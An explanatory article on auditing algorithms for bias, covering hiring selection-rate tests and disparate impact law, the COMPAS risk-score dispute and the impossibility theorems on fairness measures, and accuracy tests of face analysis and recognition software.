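# Algorithmic bias and how it is audited: the evidence and the objections

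## What algorithmic bias is and what an audit measures

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats groups of people, when the difference is unjustified or people have reason to suspect that it is. People use the term most often for systems that help decide who gets a job interview, medical care or a loan, or whom the police visit. A bias audit is a structured test of whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups.

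Hiring is a simple case because the system's output is yes or no. Employers who used the software vendor pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 online games, which measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) describe how a statistical model then turned each applicant's play into a score between 0 and 1. The output was "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it. Hiring managers were unlikely to consider an applicant further after a "do not recommend". On average, the models recommended 58.2 percent of the applicants for a position.

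### The basic measures

Auditors usually compare protected groups, meaning people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex or age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screening tool assesses 90 job applicants from each of two such groups, A and B, and that we somehow knew which of the 180 would do the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, would do well | 48 | 24 |
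| Recommended, would do badly | 12 | 6 |
| Not recommended, would do well | 6 | 12 |
| Not recommended, would do badly | 24 | 48 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool recommends. The rate is 67 percent for group A (60 of 90) and 33 percent for group B (30 of 90). A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's is 0.5. An auditor can calculate both figures from the tool's outputs and a list of each applicant's group.

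The other common measures also require knowing how people turn out. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the tool predicts. Here that outcome is good performance, and the base rate is 60 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool wrongly flags, which is 12 of 36 in group A (33 percent) and 6 of 54 in group B (11 percent). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses, which is 11 percent in group A and 33 percent in group B. A false negative harms a job applicant, because a capable person loses the chance of an interview, while a false positive harms a defendant whom a court's software wrongly rates as dangerous.

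A tool is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. This tool is calibrated because in both groups 80 percent of the recommended applicants would do well, as would 20 percent of the rest. Yet it is three times as likely to fail to recommend a capable applicant from group B as one from group A. This conflict between the measures has a mathematical cause. Employers can rarely fill in such a table, since they never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. That is one reason hiring audits mostly compare selection rates.

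### How bias gets in

Developers build most of these tools with machine learning. They give a program many past examples, and the program fits a formula that predicts each example's known outcome from its other information. If the examples include few members of some group, the formula may fit that group badly. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) mentions this as a possible reason why commercial image software had trouble classifying the gender of dark-skinned people, who were scarce in the popular collections of face images. More data does not always fix the problem, because the same information can predict an outcome well in one group and poorly in another, and a single formula for everyone then misjudges some people.

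The examples may also reflect past discrimination. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. If an employer's managers had long favoured one group, pymetrics would have trained the model to look for that group's habits of play.

Label bias arises when a model predicts a stand-in for the outcome of interest, and the stand-in's error differs between groups. For example, a court wants to know who will commit another crime, but the available data show only whom the police arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that arrest rates often differ between black and white people who commit the same offence, especially minor offences such as drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that black defendants pose. An audit that checks the predictions against arrest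 records will miss this error, because the records contain it too. Developers often predict violent offences instead, for which researchers believe the distortion is smaller.

A sound tool can also go wrong in a new setting. US agencies warned in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that developers do not always understand or allow for the contexts in which others will use their systems. For instance, a model fitted to experienced sales staff in one country may rank school-leavers in another on factors that have little to do with the job.

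The remaining route is the proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait, as a postcode may about race. Proxies are the reason why deleting the race column from the data does not remove racial information. Take six invented applicants from an employer's files:

| Past applicant | Racial group | Postcode | Test score | Got the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | North | 80 | yes |
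| Dora | B | South | 80 | no |
| Carl | A | South | 70 | yes |
| Fay | B | North | 70 | no |
| Ben | A | North | 60 | yes |
| Eli | B | South | 60 | no |

The manager hired everyone from group A and nobody from group B, whatever their test scores. Now the employer deletes the column for racial group and trains a simple model on the rest. Test scores don't help the model reproduce the manager's choices, because at each score one person was hired and one was not. Postcode does help, because two of the three northerners were hired but only one of the three southerners, so the model recommends northerners. Applied to the same six people, it picks Ana, Ben and Fay. That is two of three from group A and one of three from group B, an impact ratio of 0.5. The model picks Fay instead of Carl because of where they live.

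An actual application has many more columns, and several weak proxies together can reveal more than one alone. The inputs need not look racial. Bommasani and colleagues found racial disparities in pymetrics's recommendations, although its games contain no overt demographic information.

Deleting the column that records a protected trait can even add error. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that women usually pose a lower risk of later violence than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk. Wisconsin uses sex-specific tools for that reason. They also describe how a lender could discriminate without using race. A bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, will refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in areas where many people default. Its scores would still be calibrated if majority and minority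 borrowers within each neighbourhood default at similar rates.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual threshold for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other US agencies adopted in 1978.

The EEOC's official questions and answers on the guidelines, *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, include a worked example. An employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60 percent) and 12 of 40 black applicants (30 percent). The impact ratio is 30/60, or 0.5, well below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

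With so few people the gap might be luck, so auditors add a significance test. Bommasani and colleagues use this one:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of both groups pooled. The gap is statistically significant if $z$ is at least 1.96. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance in about one sample in twenty. In the example, the employer hires 60 of 120 people, so $\hat{p}$ is 0.5 and $z$ is 0.30 divided by 0.097, or about 3.1. The hiring process therefore has adverse impact as Bommasani and colleagues use the term, meaning an impact ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant.

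In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20 percent) and 3 of 20 black applicants (15 percent). The ratio is 0.75, which breaks the four-fifths rule, but the difference is not statistically significant ($z$ is only about 0.5). If the employer had given one job to a black applicant instead of a white one, the black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate.

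The agencies have never treated 0.8 as a strict boundary. Under the federal rule (EEOC, 2024), smaller gaps can count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. Suppose that a ban on applicants with arrest records excludes 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.94, well above 0.8. Yet the ban excludes Hispanic people at two and a half times the rate, and the agencies say they would treat it as adverse impact. When a process accepts nearly everyone, the ratio of selection rates can hide a large relative difference in rejection rates. Significance tests often fail to confirm a large and real gap when the sample is small, so the guidelines do not rely on them alone.

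An audit's result can also depend on the cut-off for passing. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports a test in which a language model rated job candidates on a five-point scale. When only a 5 counted as a pass, white candidates did worse than others. When the pass mark was 4, white candidates did better, and when it was 3, the racial gap almost disappeared. The ratings were the same each time, so an audit of a scoring tool has to use the employer's cut-off.

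### Which disparities the law forbids

An impact ratio describes a result, regardless of intent. In US employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both. Intentional discrimination is called disparate treatment. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can also be unlawful if it harms a protected group without justification.

The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required a high-school education or passing a general intelligence test, and these requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. It held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

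Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the order of proof:

1. The person complaining must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

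So the law forbids only unjustified disparities. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that the disparity from Duke Power's diploma requirement would have been legal if the requirement had been necessary for success in the job. A bias audit that reports an impact ratio of 0.5 is relevant to only the first of the three steps.

The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document without the force of law, said that an employer could be liable for software bought from a vendor, even if the vendor had wrongly given assurances about its effects. It also noted that developing an algorithm tends to produce several versions that work about equally well, and that an employer who passes over a less discriminatory one may be liable. The doctrine is now in political dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional, and the EEOC has sent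 a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Who audits, and what they can see

A developer can audit its own product, with full access to its records and code, or hire a firm to do so. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) see a conflict of interest in both arrangements, because the company can suppress or shape what the auditors publish. They add that internal auditors sometimes focus on whatever is easiest to measure.

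Outsiders also test systems without permission. Raji and colleagues credit journalists, academics and campaigners with some of the most striking discoveries of bias, but note that this work is not conventionally considered auditing. They reserve that word for when the company, its customers or an independent party engaged for the purpose checks a system against set expectations. Other researchers use the word differently. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed in Scheffler's *Opening AI's black box* (2026), defines an AI audit as systematic probing of a system without direct access to its internals.

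An auditor's findings depend on how much access the auditor has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides this access into levels. With black-box access the auditor can only choose inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access lets the auditor inspect and modify the whole model. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documents, and details of how the system works in use.

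Auditors need only black-box access to run a paired test, which submits applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually a name. If 30 of 100 applications under one set of names lead to an interview and 24 of 100 under another set do, the callback gap is 6 percentage points. Because nothing else differs, the names must account for any gap too large to be due to chance. But the applicants are fictitious, so the test cannot show how real applicants fare.

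That requires company records, which outsiders seldom get. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4 million applications from pymetrics under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto their research. Even in these records, nearly 60 percent of applicants had no race on file.

In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of the company's models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. But Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in some positions. Both findings can be true because a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold for later applicants.

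Researchers debate how much access an auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, since it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves. Casper and colleagues stress how much black-box audits miss. The results depend on which inputs the auditor tries, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

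Critics dispute what any finding of bias proves. One objection is that measures of fairness conflict, so almost any system will fail at least one. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparity is not discrimination. Defenders of algorithms add that the people who would otherwise make the decisions are more biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that remedies can do harm, including to the groups they are meant to protect.

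## Mathematical results: why measures of fairness conflict

The objection that measures of fairness conflict grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), court software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, now called Equivant, made the software. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and COMPAS turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 mean low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the scores mainly in deciding whom to release before trial.

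### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 reporters at the news organisation ProPublica tested whether the scores were biased. They explain in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that they used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, to criminal records up to April 2016. They found errors in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted defendants as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. The reporters meant to include only people they could follow for two years, which left 7,214 defendants. They treated a medium or high score as a flag.

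| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated a much larger share of white defendants than black defendants as low risk. The reporters also used a statistical model to compare defendants alike in age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending, and found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score.

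Northpointe defended the tool with the figures in the last row, which are close to equal. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company's summary of its reply, maintains that the "correct classification statistics" do not support the charge of bias. The case for this measure is that a judge who reads a score cannot know who will reoffend, but can use the share of people with that score who do.

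The equality is only rough, though. Among defendants rated low risk, 35 percent of black people and 29 percent of white people were arrested again. By the significance test in the previous section, $z$ is about 3.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Judged by arrests, a low score understated the risk of black defendants compared with white ones, which is the opposite of ProPublica's complaint.

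In September 2016, three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published a rejoinder to ProPublica titled *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They said they were not advocating for COMPAS, but they made five criticisms of ProPublica's analysis. They argued that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had built them for people on probation or parole. It had turned a graded estimate into a yes-or-no prediction by merging medium and high scores. It had mistaken a difference in average scores for bias. It had ignored the standards that psychologists and educators use to detect bias in tests. Finally, it had made too much of a result that narrowly missed statistical significance in a sample of over 10,000.

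The test under those standards is whether a score predicts the outcome equally well in each group, and whether the same score corresponds to the same outcome rate. Flores and colleagues checked this with 5,278 of the defendants. In random pairs of one defendant who had a new arrest and one who did not, the one with the arrest had the higher score 70 percent of the time among black defendants and 69 percent among white defendants. Among people rated high risk, 75 percent of black defendants and 73 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. In a model that included the ten-point score, age and sex, race did not add significantly to the prediction.

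Some of the criticisms are weaker than they appear. Broward County did use these scales on people awaiting trial, so ProPublica tested them as the county applied them. The complaint about merging categories is fair, but Flores and colleagues also recalculated the error rates counting only high scores as flags. The false positive rates fell to 14 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, which narrowed the absolute gap but raised the ratio to nearly three.

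Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that the reporters had mistakenly applied their two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend. The data therefore contain too many reoffenders, which inflates the base rates and the share of flagged people with a new arrest. The false positive and false negative rates remain largely intact, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did.

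So the central numbers on both sides held up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which retells the dispute, concludes that both sides were right because they measured different things.

### Why the error rates differ

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the dispute with a short piece of algebra. Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$, so that $pn$ of them have the outcome. The tool misses a share of them, the false negative rate (FNR), and correctly flags the rest:

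$$\text{correct flags} = pn(1-\text{FNR})$$

Now let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who have the outcome. If PPV is 60 percent, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. In general:

$$\text{wrong flags} = pn(1-\text{FNR}) \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of wrong flags divided by the $(1-p)n$ people without the outcome. The $n$ cancels, which leaves the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applied to COMPAS:

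$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, only the first factor can differ, and it rises with the base rate. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 defendants each, both with a PPV of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
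| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. If a designer raised group B's false positive rate to 40 percent to match group A's, the tool would wrongly flag 280 people in group B alongside the 180 it flags correctly. Its PPV there would fall to 39 percent, and a judge would have good reason to take a flag less seriously for group B than for group A.

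Broward's base rates in ProPublica's data were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white ones, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable if flags were to be equally reliable. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted across the range of possible cut-offs. But the identity does not fix the size of the gap, part of which arose because COMPAS missed only 28 percent of black reoffenders, against 48 percent of white ones. If it had missed 48 percent in both groups with the same PPV, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 33 percent instead of 45. That would have required a higher cut-off for black defendants, and whether to set one is a policy choice that the algebra does not settle.

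Chouldechova also calculated how the gap in false positive rates could affect sentences. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, the average difference in time served between black and white defendants who would not reoffend is 12 months times that gap. With ProPublica's figures, the difference is about 2.6 months, and the defendants' later conduct does not explain it. The consequences are different if a flag brings help instead of punishment. US federal courts, for instance, use a different risk score to target support at people under supervision, and someone wrongly flagged may get help they did not need.

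### The theorem about scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to a tool with a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30 percent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
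- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and equal false negative rates. According to the theorem, a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

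The proof needs little more than an average. If 100 people in a group have a score of 0.3 and the scores are calibrated, then 30 of them have the outcome, and 30 is also the sum of their scores. The same holds at every other score, so a group's average score must equal its base rate $p$. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average for people with it. Then:

$$(1-p)x + py = p, \quad\text{or}\quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

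The balance conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. Suppose the base rates are 50 and 30 percent and $y$ is 0.7 in both groups. Then $x$ has to be 0.30 in one group and about 0.13 in the other, which breaks the balance. The two values of $x$ can be equal only if $y$ is 1, which makes $x$ 0. Prediction is then perfect, because everyone who will reoffend gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation and the conditions no longer conflict. A designer could then meet all the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, although that score would be useless.

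Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as well as a computer's. A designer can still satisfy both balance conditions by giving up calibration.

Failing one of these measures is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless the auditor can explain why that measure is the right one. The theorem does not help with that choice, and Kleinberg and colleagues said they were not recommending a particular measure.

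### Why error rates can mislead

Corbett-Davies and Goel draw the more radical conclusion that the conflicting measures were poor ones to begin with. Their main argument concerns what they call infra-marginality.

Suppose a court knows each person's exact risk of reoffending and detains everyone whose risk is above 50 percent. One group has 50 people with a risk of 60 percent and 50 with a risk of 20 percent. Another has 25 people at 60 percent and 75 at 20 percent. The court detains only the people at 60 percent, so people with the same risk get the same treatment. In the first group, 60 people would not reoffend, and the court detains 20 of them, a false positive rate of 33 percent. In the second, 70 would not reoffend, and the court detains 10 of them, a rate of 14 percent.

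The court's rule favours neither group. The error rates differ because they average over everyone above or below the cut-off, and the groups have different shares of people at each level of risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel understand discrimination as occurring at the margin, when one group faces a stricter cut-off than the other. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 14 percent, the court would have to release about 29 of that group's 50 riskiest members, while still detaining everyone with the same risk in the second group.

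They estimated the effect in Broward's data, using predicted arrests for violent crime and assuming that society would detain anyone with a risk above 25 percent. To equalise false positive rates with the least loss, the cut-off had to be 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for black defendants. (One sentence in the paper reverses these figures, but the argument works only in this order.) The court would then detain white defendants who pose little danger and release black defendants with a fairly high risk of violence, whose victims would mostly come from their own communities. Researchers have run separate experiments to test how much accuracy such constraints sacrifice in practice.

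A tool can have a high false positive rate for a group without having worse information about that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel's model ranked defendants by risk slightly more accurately among black people than among white people. When they blurred the predictions for black defendants, the group's false positive rate fell, but it matched the white rate only when the predictions were barely better than chance.

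A group's false positive rate can also fall while its situation gets worse. In group A of the earlier table, the tool wrongly flagged 200 of the 500 people who did not reoffend, or 40 percent. Suppose prosecutors begin charging another 300 people from that group with minor drug offences, the tool rates them all low-risk, and none reoffends. The false positive rate falls to 25 percent (200 of 800), though the only change is that 300 more people face charges.

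Treating equally risky people alike can mean taking a protected trait into account. The scores used in Broward County did not account for sex. Among defendants with a score of 7, more than 60 percent of men but fewer than half of women reoffended, and women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A court that applied one cut-off to these scores would detain women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. In *The COMPAS case* (2025), Rodà recalculated ProPublica's tables by sex and found that 65 percent of flagged men reoffended, compared with 52 percent of flagged women. This gap, on the measure Northpointe chose for its defence, is much larger than the racial one. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but ProPublica reported that Broward County was not using it.

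The critique also faults calibration, because a lender can discriminate with calibrated scores. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a default risk below 15 percent, and 100 minority applicants apply, half with a 5 percent risk and half with a 35 percent risk. If the bank looks at each person's income and credit history, it approves 50 of them. If it looks only at the neighbourhood where they all live, it gives everyone a score of 20 percent. That score is calibrated, since 20 of the 100 will default, and the bank can cite it to refuse them all. Redlining, the illegal refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods, worked in much this way. To find the problem, an auditor has to ask what information the bank left out.

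Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same standard to everyone, at least as a starting point. On this view, the impossibility theorems only show that flawed measures are incompatible. But nobody knows anyone's true risk. Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, support the single standard, but to measure departures from it they require data that record outcomes accurately and come from a representative sample of people. Data from weapons searches can meet both conditions if officers choose whom to search at random. Bail and lending data usually don't, because nobody observes what a detained defendant or a rejected borrower would have done.

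### What philosophers think fairness requires

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden uses a thought experiment to argue for a similar conclusion, that most of the statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness, with calibration as a possible exception. Everyone carries a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor reads the mark and predicts heads whenever the chance is above half. It is hard to see how this predictor could treat anyone unfairly. Two rooms might each hold 100 people. In the first, half the coins have a 90 percent chance of heads and half have a 10 percent chance. In the second, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. The expected number of heads is 50 in each room, so the base rates are equal. Yet the predictor wrongly predicts heads for 10 percent of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40 percent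 in the second. If the predictor is fair, then fairness does not require equal false positive rates, even where the theorems would permit them.

Critics reply that Hedden's coin example is too idealised. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a paper by four researchers who distinguish two kinds of prediction. The coin predictor relies on a fact about the individual's own coin, whereas COMPAS has no such fact and estimates a defendant's risk from how other people with similar records behaved. Someone whom the tool groups with riskier people has a complaint that no coin-holder has, and the researchers argue that group measures may still matter for predictions of that kind. The reply limits what the example can prove, but it doesn't establish that any particular measure has to be equal across groups.

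*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) gives error rates a more modest role. Hellman, a law professor, distinguishes what a score gives us reason to believe about people from how we then treat them, and holds that fairness concerns the treatment. She focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives because it can reveal how much weight a decision maker gives to each kind of error. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 150 false positives for every 100 false negatives among black defendants, and about 76 among white defendants. A court that tolerates many needless detentions in one group to avoid a few mistaken releases, and does the reverse in the other, may care less about the first group's liberty.

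The ratio of false positives to false negatives can also differ between groups when the same rule is applied to both. The court with the 50 percent cut-off made 20 false positives and 10 false negatives in its first group, and 10 false positives and 15 false negatives in its second. This is a good reason to accept Hellman's claim as she states it, that an unequal ratio gives grounds to suspect unfairness but is not unfair in itself. She adds that more accurate algorithms would lessen the problem, and that US law leaves designers more room to use race to improve accuracy than many assume.

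In 2022 Benjamin Eva, another philosopher, proposed a criterion called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of another reoffend, average scores of 50 and 30 pass. Averages of 60 and 25 fail because the 35-point gap exaggerates the real difference of 20 points. The criterion is appealing because it allows a tool to reflect a disparity but not to enlarge it. It is also compatible with calibration, since calibrated probabilities average out to the base rate. For the same reason, the redlining bank passes. Its applicants' average score is 20 percent and 20 percent of them default, so base rate tracking does not rule out the bank's practice of ignoring what distinguished them.

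### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All of these arguments assume that the outcome data are accurate. In Broward the outcome was a new arrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. Suppose, for example, that 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit another crime. The police arrest 300 of them in the first group, where they patrol heavily, and 200 in the second. The recorded base rates are 30 and 20 percent, so an auditor who knew the theorems would conclude that the tool could not satisfy every measure. But the true base rate is 40 percent in both groups, so the conflict comes from the arrest records. A tool calibrated to those records would give the first group average scores 50 percent higher than the second group's.

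In that situation a defence like Northpointe's fails, because equal arrest rates at each score would indicate that the scores reflected the difference in policing. Similar errors occur in health care, where developers have used patients' medical costs as a stand-in for illness. The law professor Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion. Changing the algorithm would not help in those cases, because the problem is the event it predicts.

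Arrest records are most distorted for minor offences such as drug use, as noted earlier. For violent crime, Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that the racial mix of people arrested is consistent with victims' reports and surveys of offenders. One study found that white offenders were somewhat more likely than black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault. In Broward, 21 percent of black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. That difference is probably too large for policing alone to explain, though Corbett-Davies and Goel note that past discrimination helped to produce it. So the theorems probably apply to the violence scores, and some conflict between the measures there is real. They are a weaker defence of the general score, because the outcome it predicted included arrests for minor offences.

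*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) reanalysed the Broward data to measure how long defendants went without a new arrest, not only whether they reached two years without one. The study followed 8,690 people for up to 39 months after release. It found no significant racial difference among those rated medium or high risk, but among those rated low risk, black defendants were rearrested sooner and more often. The difference became detectable after about nine months and reached 6.5 percentage points. It persisted among people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale. This strengthens the earlier indication that a low score meant something slightly different for each group, and suggests that a study with a short follow-up could miss the gap.

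Two other reanalyses examine the effect of race itself on the score. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used three methods designed to separate cause from correlation and found bias against black and Hispanic people each time, with estimates from 12 to 19 percent. Any such estimate depends on how the analyst treats a defendant's criminal record. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) allows for two possibilities, and statistics alone cannot show which is right. Prior offences may be a background difference between defendants, which an analyst should hold constant. Or they may be a channel through which race affects the score, for instance because police arrest black people more readily, in which case holding them constant hides part of the effect.

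The low-risk gap Han and colleagues found is ambiguous in the same way. They suggest that black defendants may have had less access to stable housing, jobs and support after release, which would make reoffending more likely. They also mention that the police may have watched them more closely. The Broward data don't measure either of these. COMPAS underestimated these defendants' risk if hardship caused the gap, but if policing caused it, the scores may have been right about their behaviour and the arrest records wrong.

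## Accuracy tests: error rates compared between groups

Arrest records left it unclear whether some of COMPAS's apparent errors were real. An accuracy test avoids that problem by using examples whose right answers the testers already know. They run a system on the examples, count its mistakes and compare its error rates for different groups. The method suits face recognition because testers can be certain who is in a photograph.

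If a test set includes few members of a group, the overall accuracy can hide a high error rate for that group. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 faces, including only 40 of dark-skinned women. A program that gets half of those 40 wrong, and 1 percent of the rest, makes about 30 mistakes, so its developer can truthfully advertise 97 percent accuracy.

### Guessing sex from a photograph

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They first rated skin tone in two widely used collections of test faces, using a dermatologists' scale, and found that light-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of the other. So they assembled their own test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to balance sex and skin tone.

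For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 34.7 percent for IBM's product, 34.5 percent for Face++ (from the Chinese company Megvii) and 20.8 percent for Microsoft's. For lighter-skinned men, no product's error rate exceeded 0.8 percent.

The companies soon released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0 percent for IBM, 4.1 percent for Face++ and 1.5 percent for Microsoft. Amazon's product, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women. The quick improvement by the first three companies suggests that the original gaps were not inherent in the technology. However, the new results may overstate their progress, since they knew which test they had failed.

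### Three different tasks

Guessing someone's sex from an image is a form of face analysis, which describes the person, whereas face recognition establishes who the person is. Grother, a scientist who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between the two in his presentations.

Face recognition covers two tasks. A one-to-one check compares a face with a single photograph, as when a passport gate checks whether a traveller is the passport's owner. A one-to-many search compares a face with every photograph in a database, as when police try to name a suspect filmed by a security camera. In both tasks, a program gives each pair of images a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold.

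Critics object that campaigners cite *Gender Shades* as evidence against police face searches, although the study tested how well products classify gender, not how well they recognise people. They are right that these are different tasks, since a program could mistake a woman for a man and still correctly match two photographs of her. But *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, credits the study with prompting NIST to test recognition directly and measure differences between groups.

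The consequences of an error depend on the task. A false negative at a passport gate delays the traveller, while a false positive lets an impostor through. In a police search, a false positive gives investigators the name of the wrong person from the photograph database, and some such matches have led to wrongful arrests.

### The US tests

NIST published its first large study of differences in face recognition error rates between groups in December 2019. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that most performed differently across groups. NIST's main finding was that the gaps in false positives were "much larger" than the gaps in false negatives and appeared in many, but not all, of the algorithms. The campaign site Privacy SOS reports that most of the algorithms made between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for black women as for white men.

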